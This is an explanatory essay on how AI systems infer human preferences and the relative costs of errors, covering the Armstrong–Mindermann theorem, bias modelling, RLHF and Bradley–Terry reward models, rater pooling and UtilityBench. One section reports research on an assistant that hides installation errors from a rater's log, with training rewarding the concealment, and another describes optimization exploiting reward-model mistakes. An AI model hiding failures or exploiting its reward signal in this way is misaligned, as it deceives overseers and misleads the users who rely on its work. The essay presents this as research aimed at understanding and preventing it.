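The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that simplicity might be enough after all. If people do act by planning for goals, the shortest program for the chess player's policy might be one that represents what she wants and how she plans, then applies that planning to those wants. Each absurd pair would have to contain this program plus a few extra lines, so the sensible pair would be the shortest. Everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove would still be true.

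Kokotajlo thinks their reasons for the conjecture miss this possibility. The sensible pair is complicated, but so is human behavior, and any program that reproduces that behavior will be long. The search for a theory of rationality has been long, but physicists have not finished their search either. Kokotajlo argues that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by splitting them into initial conditions and laws. An absurd split could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. If absurd splits defeat Occam's razor for behavior, they should defeat it for physics too, which few philosophers of science would accept.

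Armstrong answered that physics differs from the study of human behavior. A physicist who can predict what would happen under any conditions has nothing left to do, and the equivalent for human behavior is knowing the policy. Splitting the policy into goals and mistakes is a further step that no prediction can check. Kokotajlo countered that physicists also need the right split, because they use it to work out what would have happened under different conditions.

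Armstrong also pointed out that the sensible pair contains a judgment about every action, such as that paying more for better chocolate is a preference and paying more because of a random number is a bias. Unless a short program can extract all these judgments from the policy, the sensible pair must be longer than the policy, and nobody has found such a program. Kokotajlo thought this argument assumed its conclusion, because the judgments would add no length if the sensible pair were the shortest way to generate the policy. Another participant in the discussion argued that many pairs are probably about as short as the sensible one, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the sensible one were the shortest.

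Kokotajlo seems right that the conjecture is unproved and that the arguments for it are not strong. But this is little reason to rely on simplicity, which would work only if the human mind consisted, at least approximately, of a goal and a planner. Kokotajlo doubts this too. He expects better theories of the mind to have many components, leaving people to debate which ones a machine should serve and which it should improve on. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for everything.

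A different measure of simplicity might do better, and Kokotajlo suggests one that counts a program's running time as well as its length. But the indifferent pair takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair's planner has to run the policy once for each possible action, which would count against it, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a small change to the planner lets it skip the extra work.

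### Why better prediction is not enough

A program that imitated the chess player perfectly would lose its queen too. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that this is a serious problem for any machine meant to do better than the people it learns from. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine only had to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered even this easy version wide open.

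A more accurate model of a person only brings a machine closer to imitating them. To do better than the person, the machine also needs a model of the person's mistakes, so that it can separate the behavior to keep from the behavior to discard. Christiano calls this model "the main affair." Ordinary training cannot produce it, because training selects models that fit the data, and every compatible split of behavior into goals and mistakes fits equally well. Steinhardt and Evans make the related point that machine learning is good at matching observable signals but has less to offer on hidden quantities.

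Asking what the brain evolved to do does not help. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer is reproductive success, which is not what people mean by "what they want."

In narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, people are rational enough for a simple model of error to work. Christiano doubts that such a model would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. Medical triage probably lies in between. Suppose a doctor sends home a patient with a 15% risk of an emergency. A system that only has to match the doctor can do the same, but one meant to improve on the doctor has to infer why the doctor made that decision. If the doctor underestimated the risk, the system should perhaps refer the patient. If the doctor knew the risk but considered unnecessary referrals very harmful, referring the patient would override the doctor's values.

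### Assuming particular biases

A designer can't tell a person's mistakes from their preferences by observing behavior alone. The designer also has to assume something about what counts as a mistake or a preference, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The most direct approach is to specify in advance a bias the person has.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for temptation. It models people who divide the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, when the $100 is available immediately, the person takes it instead.

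In one example, a person sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. This makes sense if the cafe seemed better from a distance and the donuts seemed better up close. Someone who foresaw the temptation might take a longer route to avoid the store. The researchers' program calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases are, given the person's route. When someone chose donuts twice and the cafe once, it calculated a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. When the model left out temptation, the program inferred that the person preferred donuts.

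The researchers used human judgment as their standard. They showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. The normative assumption is that the person's preference at a distance is the real one and that giving in to temptation is a mistake. A skeptic could say the person really prefers donuts and only likes the idea of eating vegetables.

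Specifying the wrong bias can be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline. A system that attributed the delay to short-term temptation, rather than to underestimating the work, might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night and delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

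Researchers have since modeled other human limits. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes some irrational behavior to imperfect memory, assuming that both the person and the observer know how the task works. But Skalse and Abate note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the true relationship between preferences and behavior is much more complex than any standard model. A list of known biases will probably always be incomplete.

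### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases instead. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged risks. Half of the 12 kinds also made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how each kind of person planned, then worked backward through the network to infer the rewards.

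They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough to tell mistakes from preferences, because someone who plans perfectly for a reward function R behaves in every environment like someone who plans as badly as possible for −R. They therefore tried two additional assumptions. In one version, they gave the system the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In the other, they gave it none, but started the network as a nearly perfect planner and then adjusted it.

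The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume rational planning with random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from a nearly perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the biases, with neither advantage | 2.6% |

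The method in the last row learned almost nothing about what people wanted, but it predicted their behavior better than the method that started from a nearly perfect planner. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the moves of people who planned perfectly, compared with 64% for the other method.

Learning the biases also introduced errors, because the neural network was an imperfect planner. For people who planned perfectly, an exact calculation scored 98.1%, about 11 percentage points more than the learning methods. But it scored only 8.7% for people who were rational apart from random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine data with knowledge of human biases.

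The nearly perfect starting point relies on the normative assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The version with known rewards requires someone to tell the system what people want in some tasks, which assumes part of the answer.

A related approach is to observe people while they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek et al., 2026) shows that if the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero over time, the observer can generally infer the learner's preferred action in each situation but nothing about how the other actions compare. Stronger assumptions, such as noisy rationality, make it possible to estimate the whole reward function.

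### Testing for a bias

An observer can sometimes expose a bias by intervening. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among options that sometimes succeed, and an observer who sees the choices but not the results. Suppose the user notices every success but perceives half of all failures as successes. An option that succeeds 40% of the time will then seem to the user to succeed 70% of the time, since 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs and whose option really succeeds 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer cannot distinguish the two users just by watching, however long they watch.

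An observer can detect confirmation bias more easily by intervening. The more a user with this bias believes in an option, the more likely they are to discount its failures. If the observer repeatedly makes a favorite option fail, an unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a strongly biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two kinds of user fairly reliably. The researchers acknowledge that this would be far too disruptive in practice, and they say systems should never fabricate results for real users.

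The test can distinguish only between the kinds of user included in the model. A chess player might keep playing a losing opening because she enjoys the positions it leads to. The test would classify her as biased, because it assumes that people choose options only for the success they bring.

### Asking people what was a mistake

An observer could also ask the chess player. If she groans and says she didn't see the pawn, most people would conclude that her move was a mistake. People often agree about which actions are mistakes, and almost nobody defends paying more for something because of a random number. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their theorem applies to people as well as to machines, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

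Formally, the groan is just more behavior, and a player who had lost on purpose and wanted to hide it would groan too. To use the groan as evidence, a system has to assume that people's statements and feelings about their own mistakes are mostly accurate. This assumption is plausible but has exceptions. People praise presents they dislike, they have blind spots about their own biases, and their answers can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong argues in *Normative assumptions* that people's values and the stories they tell about themselves are inconsistent, so someone still has to choose how to resolve the conflicts, and different cultures would choose differently.

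Regret, in the everyday sense, is a particularly risky guide to the costs of errors because people feel it about outcomes as well as decisions. Suppose a doctor considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and sends home a patient with a 2% risk of an emergency. That is the right decision by the doctor's own standards, which justify a referral only when the risk is above about 9%. If the patient turns out to have needed care, the doctor may still regret the decision deeply. A system that took this regret as proof of a mistake would infer that the doctor considers a missed emergency at least 49 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, because a 2% risk justifies a referral only at that ratio or higher.

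### Looking inside the mind

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and examining their thinking might reveal those reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player whose full house can lose only if her opponent holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls, which means she matches his bet so that they compare hands. If she wants money, she may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she may have inferred from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two motives correspond to opposite reward functions, but both lead her to call.

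If her mind were a readable computer program, an observer could see whether she based her decision on the cards or on his confidence, but only if the observer knew what each part of the program represented. A programmer can name a variable "probability of winning", but brain cells have no labels, so an observer of the brain would have to decide which patterns of activity count as a goal and which as a belief or an impulse, and that decision includes a normative assumption.

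Even a complete and readable program may not be enough to tell an agent's mistakes from its preferences. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until somebody presses a control button, and then switches to another. Pressing the control button again makes the agent switch back. The agent might like the first button and be under outside control when it presses the second. It might like the second and be free to press it only after the switch. Or the control button might change what it likes. The program is the same in each case. To choose between these descriptions, an observer needs a view about which influences override an agent's preferences and which change them. People face the same choice when they ask whether an advertisement informed or manipulated a customer.

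### How much has to be assumed

The theorem rules out inferring preferences from behavior without assumptions, but it leaves open whether a few uncontroversial assumptions would be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because many options lie between assuming only that explanations should be simple and assuming that people are rational apart from random errors.

Assuming that the planner can do reasonably well for most goals, not only the person's own, is modest but rules out several candidates. Requiring only that people do well by their own goals would not rule out the greedy pair, because it treats everything they do as perfect. The indifferent planner fails the broader requirement because it would make the same moves for a player who wanted to lose. A negated planner fails because it works against whatever goal it receives. The greedy planner fails whenever success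 takes several steps. If its goal were to win at chess, it would have no basis for choosing an opening move, because no opening move wins immediately.

In a discussion of Armstrong's article, one reader suggested that a few ordinary observations would be enough. For example, someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich presumably did not want to stab themselves. Armstrong replied that each such constraint removes some absurd explanations but leaves a vast number of others. A designer who excludes enough of them has more or less written the answer by hand. Shah and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the more optimistic view, since starting from a nearly perfect planner raised the average score from 2.6% to 86.4%. However, it used only simulated people on small grids.

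Assumptions like these mostly exclude bizarre explanations, but a cost ratio can depend on small differences between reasonable ones. The doctor who starts treating at a true risk of 20% is competent and wants patients to recover, whether they believe that risk is 20% or 30%. Assuming that doctors are broadly rational is therefore not enough to infer the cost ratio. A designer would also need an assumption or measurement precise enough to establish what the doctor believed the risk was.

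## Learning from ratings and comparisons

A researcher could ask a doctor directly how bad a missed emergency is. If the question describes outcomes that have already happened, the doctor has no risk to estimate, so mistaken beliefs about risk cannot distort the answer. But people find it hard to put numbers on outcomes, so AI developers usually ask which of two outcomes is better. These comparisons are now the main source of data for fitting language models to human values.

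### From comparisons to a reward model

Suppose a medical chatbot gives two answers to the same question, and raters say which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) converts many such choices into numerical rewards. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of either choice. If 75% of raters prefer A, the gap between the rewards is the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.25, or about 1.1. If B beats a third answer, C, by the same margin, A's reward must be about 2.2 above C's, and the model predicts that 90% of raters will prefer A to C. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that only the gaps can be learned, since adding 5 to every reward would not change the predictions.

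Nobody can compare every possible answer, so developers train a neural network, the reward model, to score new ones. They typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers limit how far the chatbot may move from its original behavior. They measure this by KL divergence, which is zero when the original and trained versions give every answer with the same probability, and grows as the probabilities diverge. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that DPO gives the same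 result as RLHF in the paper's setting.

If the rewards were accurate, the difference in reward between a correct answer and a faulty one would be the cost of the error, and the ratio of two such differences would be the cost ratio of the two errors.

### Order without size

Suppose 100 raters all prefer a correct answer to the same answer with a typo, and all 100 prefer a correct answer to one with the wrong drug dose. The wrong dose could kill someone, but both comparisons come out 100 to 0, so the data don't show that it is the worse error. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting gap in reward is infinite in both cases. If engineers penalize large rewards to keep the numbers finite, the two gaps come out equal.

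If the raters were asked to compare the typo with the wrong dose, all 100 would prefer the typo. This would establish the order, but the three answers would then be evenly spaced, and the wrong dose would come out exactly twice as bad as the typo. That factor of two has nothing to do with medicine and comes from having three answers in the list.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this limits every training method that uses only such comparisons. They imagine two developers who agree about which answer is better for every question but disagree about which questions matter most. Both developers would produce identical comparison data, so any algorithm would give them the same chatbot, and for some pairs of candidate chatbots that choice must be wrong for one developer. In their example, one chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error and another does slightly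 better on two other questions. Counting wins favors the second chatbot by two to one, even though the correction is worth 100 and the other two improvements are worth 0.2 each.

Trade-offs like this do occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test comparisons through a DPO run, the average improved but 27% ended up worse than at the start.

Real raters disagree, and the Bradley–Terry model uses their disagreement to estimate how much worse one answer is than another. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the correct answer to one with a misplaced comma, and 99% prefer it to one with the wrong dose. The model estimates gaps of 2.2 and 4.6, so the wrong dose appears to be about 2.1 times as bad as the comma. If we assume instead that raters' errors follow a normal distribution, the same percentages give a ratio of about 1.8. For the Bradley–Terry model to make the wrong dose ten times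 as bad, raters would have to choose it over the correct answer only about once in 3.5 billion comparisons, which is too rare for any set of human ratings to show.

The sizes therefore come from an assumption about how people make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, raters who make errors in exactly the Bradley–Terry pattern reveal more about their rewards than raters who never err, and they warn that many other patterns of error lack this property. The Bradley–Terry pattern describes choices poorly when one answer has an obvious fault. Almost everyone spots a glaring typo, and the few who choose the answer containing it have probably clicked the wrong button. They could just as easily do that if the fault were a fatal dose. Datasets seldom compare the same two answers more than once, so developers cannot observe the percentages either, and the network has to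 infer them from similar cases.

### Measuring size with gambles

Comparisons can reveal the relative sizes of costs if the options involve chance. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some numerical utility. The choices determine that utility except for its unit and zero point, neither of which affects a cost ratio.

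We could measure the cost of a wrong dose by offering a rater a choice between an answer that certainly contains a typo and a gamble that gives a wrong dose with probability q and a perfect answer otherwise. If the typo costs 1 and the wrong dose costs D, the gamble's expected cost is q × D.

| Chance of a wrong dose (q) | Rater's choice | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | The typo | D is more than 100 |
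| 1 in 10,000 | The gamble | D is less than 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Indifferent | D is 1,000 |

The doctors' referral decisions also revealed a ratio because both referring and not referring were gambles. Knowing how someone ranks the outcomes is not enough to predict such choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. Someone who ranks the win above safety and safety above the loss should take the risk only if the win is worth more than 10, but even error-free comparisons of the three outcomes do not show whether it is.

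People are bad at choosing between gambles, especially when the chances are small. According to prospect theory, they give small probabilities too much weight and treat certainty as special. Suppose a rater considers a wrong dose 1,000 times as bad as a typo but reacts to any small chance as if it were ten times larger. This rater will switch at 1 in 10,000, and the observer will calculate a ratio of 10,000. The choices reveal only the product of a distorted probability and a cost, as with the doctor who saw a true risk of 20% as 30%. Answers can also change when a question mentions the 99% of patients who are unharmed instead of the 1% who are harmed. And some people refuse to accept any chance of a death, no matter how many typos it would prevent. Taken literally, that would make the ratio infinite, but hardly anyone lives by such a rule.

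### Asking how much it matters

Whitfill and Slocum asked raters a simpler question: how much would they pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace the worse answer with the better one? Five raters judged more than 25,000 pairs and reported that each judgment took only 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A pair in which the worse answer was just an error code received 6.34 on the dataset's scale, while one in which the better answer was merely more formal and informative received 0.13.

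The researchers then trained chatbots with ordinary DPO and with a version that used the payments. The two picked the raters' preferred answer about equally often on new pairs (51.1% and 51.6%). When the researchers weighted each pair by its payment, the version that used payments scored 56.7% and ordinary DPO scored 52.8%. The payment version did worse on style. These results are roughly what one would hope for from a system that has learned which errors matter, although the improvement is modest.

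The payments were hypothetical. Money is also an awkward unit for harm because a rich rater can offer more than a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each person's payments by the typical spread of that person's payments, but this also removes any real difference in how strongly people care. A fixed budget may compress the scale, since someone who spends a tenth of it on a style improvement cannot offer 1,000 times as much to prevent a death.

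Response speed may also indicate how strong a preference is. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds on evidence that people choose faster when they have a stronger preference, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to train reward models with less data. But speed could easily mislead about how serious an error is, because a rater can spot a typo in a second but may need several minutes to notice that a dose is wrong.

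### Comparing whole classifiers

Metric elicitation was designed to find a cost ratio, and it avoids asking about small probabilities. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing a doctor the results of two classifiers and asking which is better overall. For example, if two cancer tests are given to the same 1,000 people, test A might miss 10 cancers and raise 150 false alarms, while test B might miss 20 and raise 70. A doctor who prefers A accepts 80 extra false alarms to avoid 10 missed cancers, and so treats a missed cancer as at least 8 times as bad as a false alarm, whereas preferring B implies a ratio of at most 8. The doctor is still choosing between gambles, but they are expressed in numbers of patients.

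The algorithm chooses which classifiers to show. Each cost ratio has its own best decision threshold, so the algorithm can find the ratio by finding the threshold whose results the doctor likes most. In each round it asks the doctor four questions comparing the results at five evenly spaced thresholds, then discards half of the range. Twenty questions narrow the range from a width of 1 to about 0.03. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and that no method can improve on this rate. They assume that costs add up, so that ten missed cancers are ten times as bad as one.

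*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first user study, which involved ten people aged 25 to 28 and a breast cancer dataset. The recovered weights imply cost ratios from about 1.8 to 31, and six of the ten people had ratios of 6 or 7. The researchers then asked each person 15 more questions to check the results. The recovered ratio predicted at least 87% of the answers for nine people and 73% for the other.

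All ten knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two sets of results. So a person may have a fairly stable cost ratio without being able to state it, which is an encouraging sign that the ratio could be learned from choices.

The study was small and had no baseline method for comparison. The highest ratios are also imprecise. A threshold of 0.031 gives a ratio of 31, but the final range around that threshold was about 0.016 to 0.047, so the ratio could be anywhere from 20 to 63. Participants said it would have helped to have a description of what each error would mean for patients. They had been weighing false alarms without knowing whether one led to a second scan or to surgery.

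### When training finds the reward model's mistakes

A reward model can be accurate on average and still produce a harmful system. Suppose it correctly scores 9,999 of 10,000 possible answers to a dosage question but gives the top score to the last one, which recommends a tenfold overdose. Its average error is tiny, but a chatbot that fully maximized the score would recommend the overdose every time, so the chatbot's regret would be very large. Limiting the KL divergence from the original chatbot helps only partly. If the original gave that answer once in 10,000 times, a limit of 1 nat would still allow the new chatbot to give it up to about 16% of the time.

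Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how far developers can safely optimize. Earlier experiments had found that as a chatbot moves away from its original behavior, true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and later levels off or falls. Aouad and colleagues add the number of comparisons, M. In their theory, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

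√min(log M, K),

where K is the limit on KL divergence. They tested this by letting a large reward model play the part of the human raters and training smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

Under this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. Developers should let K grow no faster than log M, because optimizing harder than the data support risks exploiting errors in the reward model. These results concern average reward, which rare disasters barely affect, so such disasters are probably even harder to learn from comparisons.

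Accuracy alone does not determine how useful a reward model is for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can improve a system much more slowly than a less accurate one if the more accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the system produces at the start of training.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Comparing outcomes avoids mistaken beliefs only if raters can see the outcomes. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an AI assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can run the installation with error messages switched off. If the log then shows nothing, the rater cannot tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it.

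Suppose the rater values an untouched system at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −6, since a hidden failure is harder to fix. A rater who sees no errors in the log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure will rate the result −0.6. The hidden failure is the worst outcome but gets a much better rating than the visible one, so training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors.

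A distrustful rater creates the opposite problem. If successful installations normally produce no output and the rater assumes that silence means nothing was done, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the rater doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove a result for settings where the same situation always looks the same to the rater. Suppose one policy looks best to the rater but isn't, and another is best but doesn't look best. Compared with the second policy, the first must show at least one of the two failures.

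Raters' incomplete knowledge of outcomes can distort a cost ratio. An unnecessary referral appears in the hospital's records, but a patient sent home with an undetected emergency may go to another hospital or die at home. If raters learn of only half of these missed emergencies and assume the rest went well, a missed emergency that is truly 10 times as costly as an unnecessary referral will look only 5 times as costly.

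If developers know what raters believe when they see a given log, they can include those beliefs in the formula. In four small simulated tests, this led to the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The standard method never found the best policy. In the fourth test, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so no number of ratings could show how the rater valued each case separately. For real tasks, developers would also have to find out what each rater believes, which is the problem that direct questions were supposed to avoid.

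### Pooling people who disagree

The raters discussed so far agree with one another. In practice, developers fit one reward model to comparisons from many people, who may disagree. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the preferences of a "mythical user" who may not resemble anyone.

Suppose a triage service asks raters to rank three options for a borderline patient: have a nurse phone in the evening, refer the patient to an emergency department, or send the patient home without follow-up. Fifty-five percent of the raters worry most about missed emergencies and rank the options phone, refer, home. The other 45 percent worry about overcrowding and rank them home, phone, refer.

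| Comparison | First group (55%) | Second group (45%) | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or refer | Phone | Phone | 100% phone |
| Phone or home | Phone | Home | 55% phone |
| Refer or home | Refer | Home | 55% refer |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison gives rewards of about 1.0 for phoning, 0 for sending the patient home and −0.5 for referral. No rater ranks the three options in that order. The rewards also place sending the patient home above referral, although 55% of raters prefer referral.

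Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain this by proving that the fitted rewards rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. Sending the patient home wins 45% of comparisons with each of the other two options, so it averages 45%. Referral wins 55% against sending the patient home but none against the phone call, so it averages 27.5%. Adding the phone call to the list therefore reversed the order of the other two.

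Pooling also ignores how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 20% of users would gain 100 from the information and the other 80% would lose 1, including it would benefit users by 19.2 on average. But users would prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The people who would suffer most from a false negative are often a minority too.

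Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are. The order is correct when disagreement affects every option in the same random way, but this condition excludes most cases in which an error harms one group much more than another.

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average utility can be lost. They let each person's utilities range from 0 to 1 and use a number β to describe how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 10, someone chooses an option worth 0.1 more about 73% of the time. If each person makes one comparison at that β, every method will in some cases achieve only about a fifth of the best possible average utility. RLHF's worst case can become exponentially worse as β grows. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method, trains a policy to do well in head-to-head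 votes against any alternative and achieves the best possible worst case. Ordinary losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

Developers can at least detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its estimated range cut this to 13.4%, and accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Developers can also collect richer data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the different types of rater in a group requires rankings of three or more answers rather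 than pairwise comparisons. In the triage example, full rankings would show the two groups immediately.

### Whose costs count

Even when designers know that raters disagree, they still have to decide whose costs a system should use. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range gives the most weight to whoever objects most, which is attractive for dangerous answers but less so for a hospital where somebody objects to every policy. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different training formulas reproduce different voting rules, and so treats the choice of formula as an ethical decision. An engineer who keeps the standard formula has chosen the voting rule called Borda count, probably without knowing it. Raters who know which rule is in use can exploit it, because ranking a favorite's strongest rival last can sometimes help the favorite.

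The choice of raters matters as much as the choice of formula. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that raters who answer inconsistently tend to judge content less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Excluding these raters would therefore make harmful answers look more costly. Doing so may be right if they answer carelessly, but would be wrong if they are sincerely undecided about hard cases.

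Whitfill and Slocum avoid the problem by treating the developer's preferences as the ones to learn, which simplifies the mathematics and gives the decision to a company. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral, and that each user should have a model fitted to their own. This works well when the person choosing bears the consequences, as with the patient who would accept ten unnecessary courses of antibiotics to avoid one untreated pneumonia. It works less well in an emergency department, where a patient who insists on a very low threshold for referral makes everyone else wait longer.

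## How well language models judge the costs of errors

Raters can judge only the cases that developers show them. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote for other reasons, much of it about how bad different outcomes are. Drug leaflets list dry mouth separately from symptoms that need an ambulance, courts set damages, and people complain, apologize and forgive. A model trained on this text can estimate the cost of an error even if no designer has specified that cost. If asked whether a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong release date for a film, it will pick the dose.

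Text also describes disasters that careful people avoid. If a hospital porter never knocks anyone over, an observer can infer only a lower bound on how bad the porter thinks an accident would be, but many people have written about what such accidents do to patients. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), an online essay, similarly argues that programmers had no way to define "happiness" in code, but that a language model learns roughly what people mean by the word from the many contexts in which they use it.

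A language model's estimates of harm are still learned from human judgment. The training text contains people's opinions about harm, along with their disagreements and blind spots. Newspapers, for example, give far more space to plane crashes than to falls at home. A designer who relies on the model's estimates also has to supply the plausible but normative assumption that what people write about harm is a fair guide to what they care about.

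### Ranking errors by their consequences

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to estimate the cost of a wrong answer to each of 15,000 questions. Half come from 17 existing tests in fields such as medicine, law and programming, and have answers that a grader can check. The other half leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the right response is to refuse or to point out the problem.

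The models judged the questions in groups of four. In each group, a model picked the question on which a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one on which it would do the least, assuming an ordinary adult would rely on the answer. With this method, called best–worst scaling, the model doesn't have to put a number on each harm. Two models judged every group. If they disagreed, a third judged it too, and if there was still no majority, two more did. Each question appeared in about five of the 18,750 groups, and these overlaps link questions that no model compared directly.

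A Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers use for reward models, turned the picks into a score, η, for each question. Lei and colleagues then converted the score into a cost:

L = 2 × e^(η − median η).

The median cost is therefore 2 and the mean is 5.1. Costs range from 0.07 to about 105. A question about the best treatment for a woman with trembling hands has a cost of 14.56, while one about the body symmetry of an obscure species has a cost of 0.91.

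The researchers also had 25 master's and doctoral students judge 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The rank correlation between the students' ordering and the models' was ρ = 0.71, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relationship. This agreement could have arisen simply because both groups ranked medical questions above trivia. To test this, the researchers shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source 9,999 times, keeping answerable and unanswerable questions separate. No shuffle produced a correlation as high as 0.71, so the models and the students must have agreed to some extent about individual questions of the same type.

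This is good evidence that language models can predict fairly well which errors people consider serious. The students often disagreed with one another, so it is harder to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the models' mistakes. The models and students agreed more when the researchers pooled more judgments from either group. Twenty-five graduate students are also a narrow sample, and patients or emergency doctors might rank the medical questions differently.

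### Which parts of the scale the researchers chose

A rank correlation compares only the order of the costs, but a decision also depends on their sizes. Those sizes come from the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the ratio of two costs equal to the odds that a judge will consider one error worse than the other. An error on the question about trembling hands has 7.3 times the cost of an error on the median question because the fitted model predicts that judges would call it worse about 88% of the time. As with raters' comparisons of a typo and a wrong dose, that percentage reflects how reliably judges agree about the order rather than how much worse one error is.

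The judges also compared errors only with other errors. Their picks could not show how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal, or how much good a correct answer does, so Lei and colleagues chose those values themselves:

| Response | Utility | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | Researchers' choice |
| Refusing a question that has no proper answer | +1 | Researchers' choice |
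| Refusing a question that has an answer | −2 | Researchers' choice |
| Wrong answer | −L | Models' picks, with the median set to 2 by the researchers |

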